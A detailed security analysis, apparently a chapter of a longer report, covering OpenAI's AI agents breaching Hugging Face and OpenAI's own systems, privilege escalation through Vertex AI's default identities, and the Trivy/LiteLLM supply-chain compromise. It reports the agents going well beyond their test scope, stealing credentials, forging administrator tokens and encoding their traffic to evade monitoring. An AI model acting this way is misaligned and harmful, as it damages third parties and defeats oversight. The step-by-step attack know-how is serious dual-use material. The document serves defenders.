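A stolen key is also slower to cancel, because services often keep their own copy of the list of trusted public keys and update it from time to time. If a company removes a stolen key from the list at noon, a service that updates every ten minutes will stop accepting forged tokens by 12:10, but one that updates every six hours may accept them until evening. Until then, the thief can keep writing new tokens for the slower service, so short token lifetimes do not help much. Hugging Face replaced its key, but the danger lasted until each service stopped trusting the old one.

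Something similar happened at OpenAI. On 13 July, agents stole the key that signed administrator tokens for an internal server, which supplied software packages to OpenAI's research machines. Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found the stolen key in a part of the server that required no login. They decrypted it and created a new administrator token for themselves. OpenAI notes that the agents could keep their access without a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials at any time.

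### What the agents took, and the code change that did not ship

The agents got what they were looking for. skybrian-links reproduces Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content they accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The only customer records they read concerned search queries. According to noze, they also read an internal database, but network logs rule out bulk copying. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and searched for credentials in Hugging Face's cloud accounts and staff messaging system. They encrypted some of the stolen secrets and put them in public places where other agents could fetch them.

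They also obtained a GitHub App token that could write to a few of Hugging Face's internal repositories. A GitHub App is an identity that lets a program work with code repositories. The agents reached a build pipeline, where some attacks begin, only on the last day, 13 July. That day, one agent altered a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the main code.

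The malicious edits to the build scripts did not ship. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face's policy on what its pipeline could execute blocked them. The company later checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

According to OpenAI, however, the draft triggered an automated job, which sent a signal to an outside address before the pull request was closed without a merge. Code in a job may reach the job's secrets even if nobody accepts the change, so the policy protected Hugging Face's users better than it protected the pipeline.

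### OpenAI's and Modal's own credentials and accounts

The agents attacked Hugging Face from a machine at Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Early press reports made this sound like a second break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems, while Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) described access to a customer's account.

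According to OpenAI's later, more specific report, a Modal customer was running an application for CyberGym, another test of hacking skill, and had left it open to the internet without a login. An agent exploited the application and gained root access inside the customer's container. Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". At Hugging Face, by contrast, a foothold in one pod led to the node and then to other machines. But the agents could already run programs and relay traffic from inside the Modal container, so the incident was a weak test of Modal's isolation.

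Fortune reports that the agents got into four accounts at four services. One was a user's account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name. The agents found the user's leaked password or key in a public archive and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store tools and stolen credentials.

Most of the compromise of OpenAI's own systems happened on 19 July, and OpenAI says it did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used a recently published Linux flaw to gain root access to a machine in the research environment. They became administrators of an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster and obtained tokens for the company's secrets store, cloud identity service and build platform. They also created public entry points in its cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and reports no effect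 on customer data.

These actions set off an alert that led OpenAI's staff to find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison notes that this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

### How much of the attack depended on software flaws

trackr.live argues that nearly everything after the first foothold used credentials that the system was designed to accept or permissions that Hugging Face had already granted. The table tests this by pairing each step with the closest ATT&CK technique and with whatever made the step possible.

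| Step | ATT&CK technique | What made it possible | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a dataset | Valid Accounts | A user's leaked token | Exposed credential |
| Read the worker's files | Exploit Public-Facing Application | The loader accepted local paths | Software flaw |
| Run code in the worker | Exploit Public-Facing Application | The loader ran code in templates | Software flaw |
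| Log in as the node | Cloud Instance Metadata API | Pods could reach the metadata service | Access already allowed |
| Get the storage driver's tokens | Steal Application Access Token | Nodes may request tokens | Access already allowed |
| Take over the node | Deploy Container, Escape to Host | The driver could create privileged pods | Access already allowed |
| Read the cluster's secrets | Container API | The agents' accounts could read them | Access already allowed |
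| Administer other clusters | Valid Accounts | The connector had unrestricted rights | Access allowed by mistake |
| Forge identity tokens | Private Keys, Forge Web Credentials | The signing key was in a secret | Stolen key |
| Alter source code | Poisoned Pipeline Execution | The GitHub App could write | Access already allowed |

None of the seven steps after entry needed a software flaw. Six used access that Hugging Face had allowed, in one case by mistake. Nobody had given the agents permission for the other step, forging tokens, although they had obtained the key by an ordinary read of a secret. So trackr.live's interpretation fits the main chain well.

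The flaws still mattered. The agents had 14 working user tokens before they exploited any flaw in Hugging Face's own systems, but those tokens did not get them inside. The "allowed" steps differ in how easily Hugging Face could have prevented them. For instance, Kubernetes needs nodes to request tokens, but Hugging Face could have avoided sharing one unrestricted account across several clusters.

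The table also leaves out routes that the agents did not need. According to OpenAI, they found another HDF5 flaw that leaked part of a worker's memory, and tested a way to write files to a worker. In OpenAI's own network, they used the Linux flaw to take over a machine. Tighter permissions at Hugging Face would have blocked the route they took, but attackers this capable might have looked for more flaws and still got in.

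The case still supports the claim that the model is often not the weakest point. No model at Hugging Face misread an input or followed a planted instruction, and the same attack would have worked on a company that showed previews of spreadsheets. The case is weaker evidence about how attackers choose between a model and the infrastructure around it, because these agents were seeking stored files and had little reason to attack a model.

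### The alerts that nobody received

Hugging Face's security software detected the attack while it was under way. In its first notice, Hugging Face credits an AI-assisted system with connecting separate signals and flagging the break-in. According to trackr.live, the system connected the signals but did not raise the alert's severity, so it never called the engineer on duty. noze reports that the signals were never connected. trackr.live's account fits better with the first notice and with Hugging Face's later change to have serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

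The agents first stole credentials early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. That gave them more than two days, and it mattered that most of this time fell on a weekend. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls the critical measure "time to conviction", roughly the time defenders take to become sure that scattered signs belong to one attack. Hugging Face had some of the signs early but took too long to act on them.

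Some of the agents' steps are hard to spot even with monitoring. Nodes request tokens constantly, so an alert for every request would be useless. trackr.live suggests alerting when a node requests a token for a service account that has no pod on that node. That may not have caught this attack, because storage drivers usually run a pod on every node. The request to list permissions was a better sign, since a node has little reason to check a storage driver's permissions. These requests are visible only if a team keeps Kubernetes' audit logs, which are off by default in AWS's managed version.

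AWS also sells GuardDuty, a service that can detect when somebody uses a machine's credentials outside AWS or from another customer's account. But if the activity continues, GuardDuty may come to treat it as normal and stop reporting it, so a team should investigate the first alert even if no more arrive.

The agents had also disguised their traffic. Hugging Face's first search of its logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, and it found the rest after working out how they encoded their messages. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

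### Which controls would have cut the chain

| Control | What it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets in an isolated program without credentials | Theft of credentials from the worker's settings | Flaws in the isolation |
| Block pods from the metadata service | Login as the node | Credentials stored in the worker itself |
| Take away the storage driver's right to create pods | The new privileged pod | Other accounts with the same right |
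| Refuse new privileged pods | Escape from a new pod to the node | Privileged pods already running |
| Give the connector a separate, limited account in each cluster | One credential for several clusters | Damage within the first cluster |
| Keep the signing key where no program can copy it | Theft of the key | Misuse by an intruder who can request signatures |

Hugging Face has closed the two flaws in its loader, blocked all pods from the metadata service and tightened its rules on which pods its clusters accept. On AWS, a team can block ordinary pods by limiting how far the metadata service's replies travel, but this doesn't stop pods that share the node's network connection. Some storage drivers also rely on the service, so a team has to test the block before applying it everywhere.

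The two companies' accounts also suggest different answers to how much the block would have achieved. In trackr.live's account, the agents read the connector's credential after they had gone through the node and the storage driver. OpenAI reports that an agent read it with a compromised worker's service account token. If that means the worker's own account, there were two routes:

- worker → node → storage driver → connector → other clusters
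- worker → worker's service account → connector → other clusters

Blocking the metadata service would have closed only the first route. Both routes pass through the connector, so limiting its rights was the best single defence against the spread to other clusters. It would not have protected the cluster where the agents started, because the storage driver's rights there were already enough to take over nodes.

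Token requests are harder to restrict. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited which services a node can request tokens for. But almost every pod has a token for the cluster's own control plane, so the agents' request would have been within the limit, and trackr.live doubts that the setting would have stopped them. Reducing the permissions of the accounts behind the tokens is more practical. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) presents a tool that looks for excessive permissions in operators, which are add-ons that manage other software in a cluster. The storage driver also had excessive permissions.

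A company can also replace stored secrets with short-lived identities that each program obtains as it runs. This would leave fewer keys to steal, but wouldn't protect programs on a node that an attacker already controls. *The Machine With Many Faces* (Garzi, 2026) shows that under SPIFFE/SPIRE, a widely used system of this kind, an attacker with root access can obtain the identities of other programs on the same node. Sensitive programs, such as the one that issues identity tokens, are therefore safer on nodes that never open untrusted files.

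Encrypting the signing key in storage would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it. AWS's key management service can hold the type of key that Hugging Face used and sign tokens without revealing it. But an intruder in the program that issues tokens could still ask the service to sign false ones. trackr.live recommends placing a separate program between the issuing program and the key service to check each token's owner, destination and lifetime before requesting a signature. This setup makes the login system slower, and logins stop working whenever the key service does.

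The attackers entered through two flaws in the software that opened users' datasets. They got furthest by using the connector's shared, unrestricted account, and they stole test solutions from five datasets, four private code repositories and a large number of credentials. The build pipeline's policy worked well enough to keep their change out of any release. Blocking the metadata service and limiting the connector's account would have kept them from getting nearly as far. If an alert had reached somebody on Saturday, the attack could have been stopped before they used most of what they had stolen.

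## Google Vertex AI: default service accounts on a managed machine learning platform

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to exploit software flaws before they could take a cluster node's credentials. On a managed machine learning platform, customers routinely run their own code on machines that hold credentials. The cloud provider supplies the machine and, by default, its identity. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested these default identities on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for training and running models. In one test, they copied every deployed model in a project, Google's term for a group of cloud resources with its own permissions. Google now calls the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but the studies use the old name.

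### The identity that comes with a job

Google runs a customer's training job on a machine in a separate project that Google manages. The job has to read training data from the customer's project, so it needs an identity with access to that project. By default it gets a service agent, which is a service account that Google creates and manages. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the job acts with the permissions of its own identity, regardless of the permissions of the person who created it.

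Suppose the insurer moves its claims model to Vertex AI. A data scientist without permission to open the payroll files may still be allowed to start training jobs. If the training program tries to read those files, Google Cloud checks only the service agent's permissions. According to a warning in the same documentation, these can cover all the project's stored files and all its data in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis.

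Providers have practical reasons for such broad defaults. Google can't know which bucket a customer's program will need, so a narrow default would make many first jobs fail with a permission error. One service agent also serves all the custom training jobs in a project, so it needs every permission that any of them needs. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, a study of default roles on AWS, found open-source projects with similarly broad defaults, often chosen so that users don't have to select buckets by hand. Defaults can also come from an older underlying service. Vertex AI's notebooks can run under the default account of Compute Engine, Google's general service for renting machines. The security company Tenable considers that account overprivileged.

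### From one training job to a whole project

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ModeLeak* in November 2024. The researchers, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty (The Hacker News, 2024), started with a single permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create, which allows its holder to start a custom training job.

The researchers submitted a job whose program gave them remote control of the machine running it. The machine ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, and they obtained that agent's token from its metadata service. With the token, they could list the project's service accounts, access every BigQuery table, and read, change, create or delete every storage bucket. They also found private Google repositories named in a setup script on the machine. They downloaded software from these repositories that their original account couldn't access, but couldn't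 tell how much else was exposed.

A model on Vertex AI has a setting that specifies the container image, or packaged program, that will run it. In their second attack, the researchers exported a harmless model, changed this setting to an image of their own and imported the modified model. Their program started when they deployed the model. Unit 42 warns that a data scientist could accidentally deploy such a model from a public repository, but in the test the researchers deployed it themselves.

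This time the code ran as another account, custom-online-prediction, in the project that Google manages. The account could only read. Kubernetes refused all the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything, but they could still steal the models:

1. The account could list three Kubernetes clusters and fetch login details for them.
2. The clusters' records named the container images of deployed models, including other teams' models.
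3. The account's token was enough to download those images.
4. The account could also list and copy the storage buckets that held the models' files.

Some buckets contained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's web console had disabled the export button for these models, but the storage permissions still allowed the adapter files to be copied. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a thief would need access to that too, but the adapter contains much of what the customer paid to train.

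Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both problems but doesn't describe the changes. According to Google Cloud's current guide to custom service accounts, training programs still run as the Custom Code Service Agent by default. The account that serves models can read their files, and Google tells customers not to rely on it for anything else.

### The identities given to deployed agents

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested the machine's credentials from the metadata service. Any call to the agent triggered the tool, and the agent's reply included the token. The tool was ordinary code, so the attack did not depend on manipulating a model. Unit 42 did not test whether an outsider could prompt a benign agent to reveal its token.

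The token belonged to another default identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Its permissions to list and read buckets and files (storage.buckets.get, storage.buckets.list, storage.objects.get and storage.objects.list) covered all the stored data in the customer's project. The researchers also used the token to download the images at the core of Agent Engine from restricted Google repositories. In the Google-managed project, they found deployment files that named other internal buckets.

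Several controls limited what an attacker could do. Google Cloud refused access to a restricted bucket named in those files. Google also told the researchers that the service agent cannot alter the production images, so an attacker could not have used this route to plant code in other customers' agents. The token's scopes, which limit the services it can be used with, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the agent would also have needed permissions that Google does not grant by default to use those services. Unit 42 still objects to the scopes because customers cannot edit them.

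Two months earlier, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had reached the same service agent in *Double Agent*, starting with less access. They needed only permission to update an existing AI agent (aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update). They hid their program in a currency conversion tool and triggered it by sending the agent a query. An update normally passes through a storage bucket, but Vertex AI accepted a public bucket from any account, so they needed no storage permission in the victim's project. Besides the stored files, they could read users' chat sessions and the agents' long-term memories.

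Their other route began with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, and worked in projects that used Ray, open-source software for spreading AI work across many machines. Two of the role's permissions, aiplatform.persistentResources.get and aiplatform.persistentResources.list, were enough for Google's web console to offer a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, the researchers took the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity from the 2024 study. The agent had permission to create tokens for other service accounts, but the token's scopes blocked this. The scopes did allow reading and writing in storage and BigQuery, so the default identity was still powerful fourteen months after Unit 42 announced Google's fixes.

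Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to the product team. In response to Unit 42, Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account for each agent. It has also changed how its kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.

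All these routes require some access to the project, or a victim who imports a stranger's model. Unit 42's third finding, from June 2026, was an attack that required neither. If a user uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's Vertex AI SDK for Python sent it to a temporary bucket whose name it built from the project's ID and region. An attacker who knew the ID could create that bucket first, receive the victim's model and quickly swap in a malicious one, so that the victim deployed the attacker's code. Project IDs are often public, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0 of the SDK, and Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

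### Why starting a job can mean acting as its identity

Anyone who can run code of their choice under a cloud identity effectively has that identity's permissions as well as their own. In the insurer's attack graph, the right to start a training job links the data scientist to the service agent, so the data scientist can reach everything the agent can read. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program uses its greater authority on behalf of someone with less.

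Google's "act as" permission is meant to control this. According to Prefect, whose software submits Vertex AI jobs, the submitter needs this permission for any service account they name. If they name none, the job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, and Unit 42 obtained that agent's powers using only the permission to create jobs. A user therefore needs an extra permission to run a job as an account with fewer powers than the default.

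AWS checks a similar permission, PassRole, but only when someone assigns a role to a machine or job, as Grzelak explains in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*. Anyone who can later change the code that the machine or job runs gets the role's permissions without passing the check. Grzelak demonstrated this on a SageMaker notebook by stopping it, adding a startup script and starting it again. He doubts that "vulnerability" is the right word and prefers to call it a side effect of the platform's design.

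On Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's equivalent of Vertex AI, permission to write to storage could have the same effect. In 2025, Orca Security, a cloud security company, described a test with a user who could only read and write the workspace's storage account. That account held the scripts that Azure ran for each step of a job. The researcher replaced one of them, and the next scheduled run executed the new version with the machine's identity. The researcher first used this to print a stored secret in the job's log.

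By default, the machine could also obtain tokens for the person who had created it. In the test, that person owned the whole subscription, the Azure unit that groups a customer's resources. The replacement script used the owner's token to make the test user an owner too.

| Platform | Right the attacker starts with | How the attacker's code gets in | Identity gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training | Create a custom job | The attacker supplies the program | Custom Code Service Agent |
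| Vertex AI agents | Update an agent | The attacker rewrites one of its tools | Reasoning Engine Service Agent |
| Ray on Vertex AI | View the cluster | The web console offers a command line | Custom Code Service Agent |
| SageMaker notebooks | Stop, change and start a notebook | The attacker adds a startup script | The notebook's role |
| Azure Machine Learning | Write to the workspace's storage | The attacker replaces a script before a scheduled job runs | The machine's identity or its creator's |

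A review of only the permission to create jobs would miss most of these routes. Even read-only roles need testing. Besides the Ray case, NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a since-fixed flaw that let a user with Azure's Reader role run code in notebooks.

### What IBM's tests add

The Vertex AI studies started from a permission the researchers already had. Hawkins's simulated attacks on IBM's clients show how an attacker might get one. In one simulation, the team tricked an employee with a phishing message, gained stronger rights in the company's user directory and took over a data scientist's workstation, which held a login for Azure Machine Learning. A notebook there contained a plain-text password for MLflow, open-source software that tracks training runs and stores finished models. The team used the password to download a model, without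 exploiting a flaw in either platform.

In another scenario, an attacker finds AWS keys in a public GitHub account and then uses the startup-script method that Grzelak describes. Hawkins gives AWS's full-access policy for SageMaker as the minimum permission for this attack. Grzelak's steps use only a few of the actions that policy allows, so a custom role that looks much narrower could be just as dangerous.

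Hawkins's model-replacement attack on SageMaker needed write access to storage but only read access to SageMaker itself. As in Orca's test, an administrator might see the storage permission as just a way to handle files, but it let the attacker choose what the serving machine would run. On Azure, Hawkins's team phished a data scientist's token and used it to replace a model in the same way.

### Who is responsible for the defaults

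Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It had taken a similar position when Orca reported a problem in Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs on demand. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that customers can grant overly broad permissions that someone could abuse, but decided this was not a security issue. AWS told Aqua Security that SageMaker and the other services in its study were operating as expected.

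The providers have a reasonable case. Their platforms exist to run customers' code under an identity that can reach customers' data, and the providers can't tell which uses a customer would object to. Narrowing a default for existing customers would break jobs that depend on it. The providers also document alternatives. AWS, for example, advises customers who don't want the full SageMaker access in its automatically created role to write their own role.

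Researchers reply that many customers keep the defaults. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations with Vertex AI notebooks had at least one running under the overprivileged default Compute Engine account. Among organisations using SageMaker, 91% had at least one notebook on which users had full control of the machine, which is also a default. These figures show that most of these organisations have a risky default on at least one notebook. They don't show how often customers change the defaults, because a company that has secured 99 of its 100 notebooks still counts. The Compute Engine account is also a different identity from the service agents in the Unit 42 studies. Tenable, like most of the companies behind these findings, sells products that look for such problems.

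The providers' actions suggest that they accept part of the criticism. AWS narrowed the role that SageMaker's quick setup creates, which could previously read and write every bucket in the account. It also emailed affected customers, telling them to restrict their existing roles. Azure now runs jobs from a saved copy of their code, so later changes to the code in storage don't affect scheduled jobs. Microsoft has also promised that a future version will turn off the setting that exposed the creator's token.

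It seems fairest to hold whoever can change a setting responsible for it. Customers can choose another identity for a training job, and those who store sensitive data next to experimental code should do so. Customers cannot edit the scopes of an agent's token or restrict access to Google's private repositories. They also could not reasonably have guessed that a role called Viewer gave full control of a machine.

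### How much the studies prove

Unit 42 and Orca demonstrated their attacks in environments they had set up themselves. A successful test proves that a route existed in that configuration on that date, but not how many customers had the same configuration, whether their monitoring would have raised an alarm, or whether any criminal has used the route. In ATLAS's terms, the techniques are demonstrated but not realized. Hawkins's scenarios are closer to real conditions, but clients who pay for such tests may not be typical, and he doesn't say how often his team failed.

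The studies show that the model can be something other than the weakest point. None of the attacks required a model to misread an input or obey a planted instruction. The "poisoned" model in the 2024 study was a container that ran the attackers' program, and its weights did not matter. The studies don't show how often the weakest point lies outside the model, because researchers who set out to test permissions are likely to find problems with them.

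### Narrower identities and fewer people who can assign them

The main defence is to give each job its own identity, with access only to the data it needs. On Vertex AI, the customer creates a service account and specifies it when starting the job or deploying the model. If the insurer did this for its claims model, a malicious training program could read the claims but not the payroll files. However, Google Cloud allows only 20 such accounts per project, region and service, so a large team may have to share them. Batch prediction jobs also still use the default service agent to reach storage and BigQuery.

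Google now offers an identity that belongs to a single agent. Google Cloud notes that other identities can't impersonate it and that developers can't create long-lived keys for it. By default, its tokens also work only where the agent runs. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a token used elsewhere produces an error, which would have stopped Unit 42 from using its stolen token on another machine. Malicious code inside the agent could presumably still use the token, so the agent's permissions have to be narrow as well. Customers have to choose this type of identity when they create the agent.

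Companies should also limit who can assign identities, which on AWS means allowing PassRole only for named roles. They should also restrict who can change code after the role is in place, including startup scripts, agents' tools and any storage from which a job loads its program. Monitoring has to cover both role assignments and code changes. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* describes an alert for when someone unexpected assigns a role to a new SageMaker job or notebook. Grzelak's attack wouldn't trigger it, because the notebook already had its role. He recommends looking for anyone who stops, changes and restarts a notebook, especially one they don't normally manage.

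Administrators need to remove unused permissions regularly, partly because better defaults don't necessarily fix old accounts. AWS's emails, for example, asked customers to fix their existing roles themselves. On Vertex AI, the shared service agent's permissions are harder to trim, since one team may need a permission that another never uses. Separate projects help because a service agent gets its default permissions in its own project, and an administrator must grant it access to data in any other. The insurer could therefore keep experiments in one project and production models in another, as Unit 42 also recommends. An intruder in an experimental job would then have no default route to the production weights.

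In the Vertex AI studies, the researchers gained access using permissions to start a job, deploy a model, update an agent or view a cluster, and in one case by exploiting a predictable bucket name. The Custom Code Service Agent gave them the most access to the customer's data, while a read-only serving account was enough to copy the models. They took models and adapters from a test project and private software from Google. They were blocked from changing Google's production images and lacked the permissions to access Gmail and Drive. Giving each job its own identity with narrow permissions would have protected most of the project's data, and keeping production in a separate project would have prevented the malicious model from reaching the production models.

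## Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026: a security scanner opens the build pipeline

The researchers who attacked Vertex AI mostly started with some permission in the target's project. Attackers don't need such permission if they can tamper with software that the target installs automatically. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP planted malicious code in Trivy, a security scanner. The group then used a credential stolen through Trivy to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which many companies use to connect their programs to AI models.

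LiteLLM is open-source software maintained by the company BerriAI. Developers can build it into a program as a library or run it as a model gateway, a server that passes requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, looks for known vulnerabilities in code, containers and settings, and thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines.

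### An incomplete change of credentials

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub Actions workflow at Trivy and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, while Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* names the account MegaGame10418. It is unclear how the access passed to TeamPCP.

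Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones kept working. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), Aqua did not revoke them all at once. The replacement took a few days, and during that time an intruder with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets.

On 19 March at 17:43 UTC, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the GitHub action that runs the scanner, to malicious code. They did the same to all seven tags of a related action, setup-trivy. They also used aqua-bot, the service account that handled Trivy's releases, to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Aqua contained this within three hours, but the attackers got back in and on 22 March published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of container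 images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected images between 18:24 UTC on 19 March and 01:36 UTC on 23 March.

### Movable tags and fixed hashes

Git, which stores most projects' code, identifies each saved version by a hash, a long number calculated from the version's contents and history, so changing a single character changes the hash. A tag is a readable label, such as a version number, that points to a saved version. Someone with enough rights over the repository can usually point it to another. A pipeline that requests an action by its tag therefore runs whatever the tag points to at the time. If it requests the action by its hash, it gets either the original code or an error.

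The attackers made the switch hard to notice. For each tag, they took Trivy's latest code, replaced one script, and copied the author, date and message of the version the tag pointed to before. The new script stole secrets first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Some signs of forgery remained, since the new versions lacked GitHub's digital signature and some were dated 2021 although they followed a version from March 2026. But GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the tags after moving them, and recommends relying only on full hashes.

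A hash protects only the code it identifies. If an action downloads another program while it runs, the pipeline has to pin that program's version too.

### How a scanner could reach a publishing token

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their own pipeline. All its steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a build service. That environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the scanning step installed Trivy without specifying a version.

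The credentials were in environment variables, named values that a program can read when it starts. Programs normally pass these variables to any program they launch, so the scanner received the publishing credentials along with its own settings. It didn't need those credentials to check software for vulnerabilities. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 variables, which the report counts as secrets. They included the PyPI credentials, GitHub tokens, cloud keys, database addresses and keys for many AI providers.

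Investigators have not established how the malicious Trivy ran at LiteLLM. Boost Security sampled the scanning job's logs from 19 to 24 March and found only the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows did not use trivy-action, so the malicious version probably did not arrive through the redirected tags. Boost thinks it more likely that a job or a developer downloaded it from GitHub or as a Docker image. Dholakia and Jaff still believe that a compromised Trivy ran during the scan, and PyPI also traces the stolen token to Trivy.

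Accounts also differed on how the malicious releases reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK first reported that LiteLLM's compromised build had published them, while LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the pipeline. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts covered different stages of one attack. A direct upload fits the evidence better, since LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no matching release tags and its main code was clean, so users who reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

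### What the malicious releases did

The first release, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Thirteen minutes later, the attackers published 1.82.8, which added a file that Python processes every time it starts. Any Python program on the machine could then trigger the theft, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because several popular tools for building AI agents install it automatically.

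The malware searched for more than 50 kinds of sensitive data, according to Trend Micro. It copied cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the API keys that companies use to access paid AI models. It also requested the machine's AWS credentials from the metadata service. If it found AWS keys, it used them to request more secrets from AWS's password store.

In a Kubernetes cluster, the malware tried to read every secret and then start a privileged pod on each node. The pod could write to the node's disk, where it installed a program that restarted with the machine. It was disguised as a "System Telemetry Service" and contacted the attackers' server every 50 minutes for further software. OpenAI's agents used much the same method to take over nodes at Hugging Face four months later.

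The table is based on Trend Micro's mapping to ATT&CK and its distinction between what the code could do and what investigators have confirmed.

| Tactic | Technique | What the malware did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Python | Ran hidden code when Python started | Confirmed |
| Credential Access | Credentials In Files | Copied keys and passwords from the disk | Confirmed |
| Credential Access | Cloud Instance Metadata API | Requested the machine's AWS credentials | Present in the code |
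| Lateral Movement | Deploy Container | Started a pod on every node | Present in the code, no confirmed case |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | Used the pod to write to the node's disk | Present in the code, no confirmed case |
| Persistence | Systemd Service | Installed a program that survived restarts | Present in the code |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | Sent encrypted data to a lookalike LiteLLM address | Confirmed |
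| Command and Control | Web Protocols | Checked a server for more software | No confirmed delivery |

When Trend Micro examined the attackers' server, it was returning a YouTube link, which the installed program treated as a signal to do nothing.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI says it was 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Trend Micro says about three hours.

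PyPI's figure is the most convincing, partly because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It also fits the other evidence. The first public warning on GitHub appeared at 11:48 UTC, about half an hour after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two releases. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so for all versions of LiteLLM combined. Over two and a half hours, it is about 780 a minute, from which PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were taking the newest version automatically.

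The attackers tried to suppress the warning, using Dholakia's GitHub account, which they had taken over, to close the report an hour after it appeared. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments beneath it were generic messages, such as thanks for a helpful answer, posted from what appear to be real developers' stolen accounts. The attackers also used Dholakia's account to make 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public in just over three minutes. Several had names suggesting they held customers' production settings, and one contained a private key.

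A bug in the malware helped people discover it. The malware started so many copies of itself that machines ran out of memory, and a researcher testing a plugin traced the problem to LiteLLM. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued unnoticed for days or weeks without this bug.

### How many organisations were exposed

The widely repeated figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines come from files that the attackers stole and that security companies obtained months later. The estimates below measure different things.

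| Source | Estimate | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Over 119,000 downloads | Registry's count for the two LiteLLM releases |
| CloudSEK, in The Hacker News | Over 2,500 organisations, about 434,000 files | Matched stolen files to organisations by the names of build machines and developers' email domains |
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 company domains | Matched 118,829 records from build machines, out of 433,909 stolen files |
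| SOCRadar | 2,188 organisations | Analysed individual records, including the dates of theft |
| Australian police, in iTnews | Over 1,000 organisations, over 500,000 credentials | Police estimate for the wider campaign |

CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 were files and data transfers, not separate pipelines, and that its total was not a count of victims. One file corresponds to roughly one run of a job, so a busy pipeline could account for thousands of files. Some news reports, including TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, misreported the number as 434,000 compromised pipelines.

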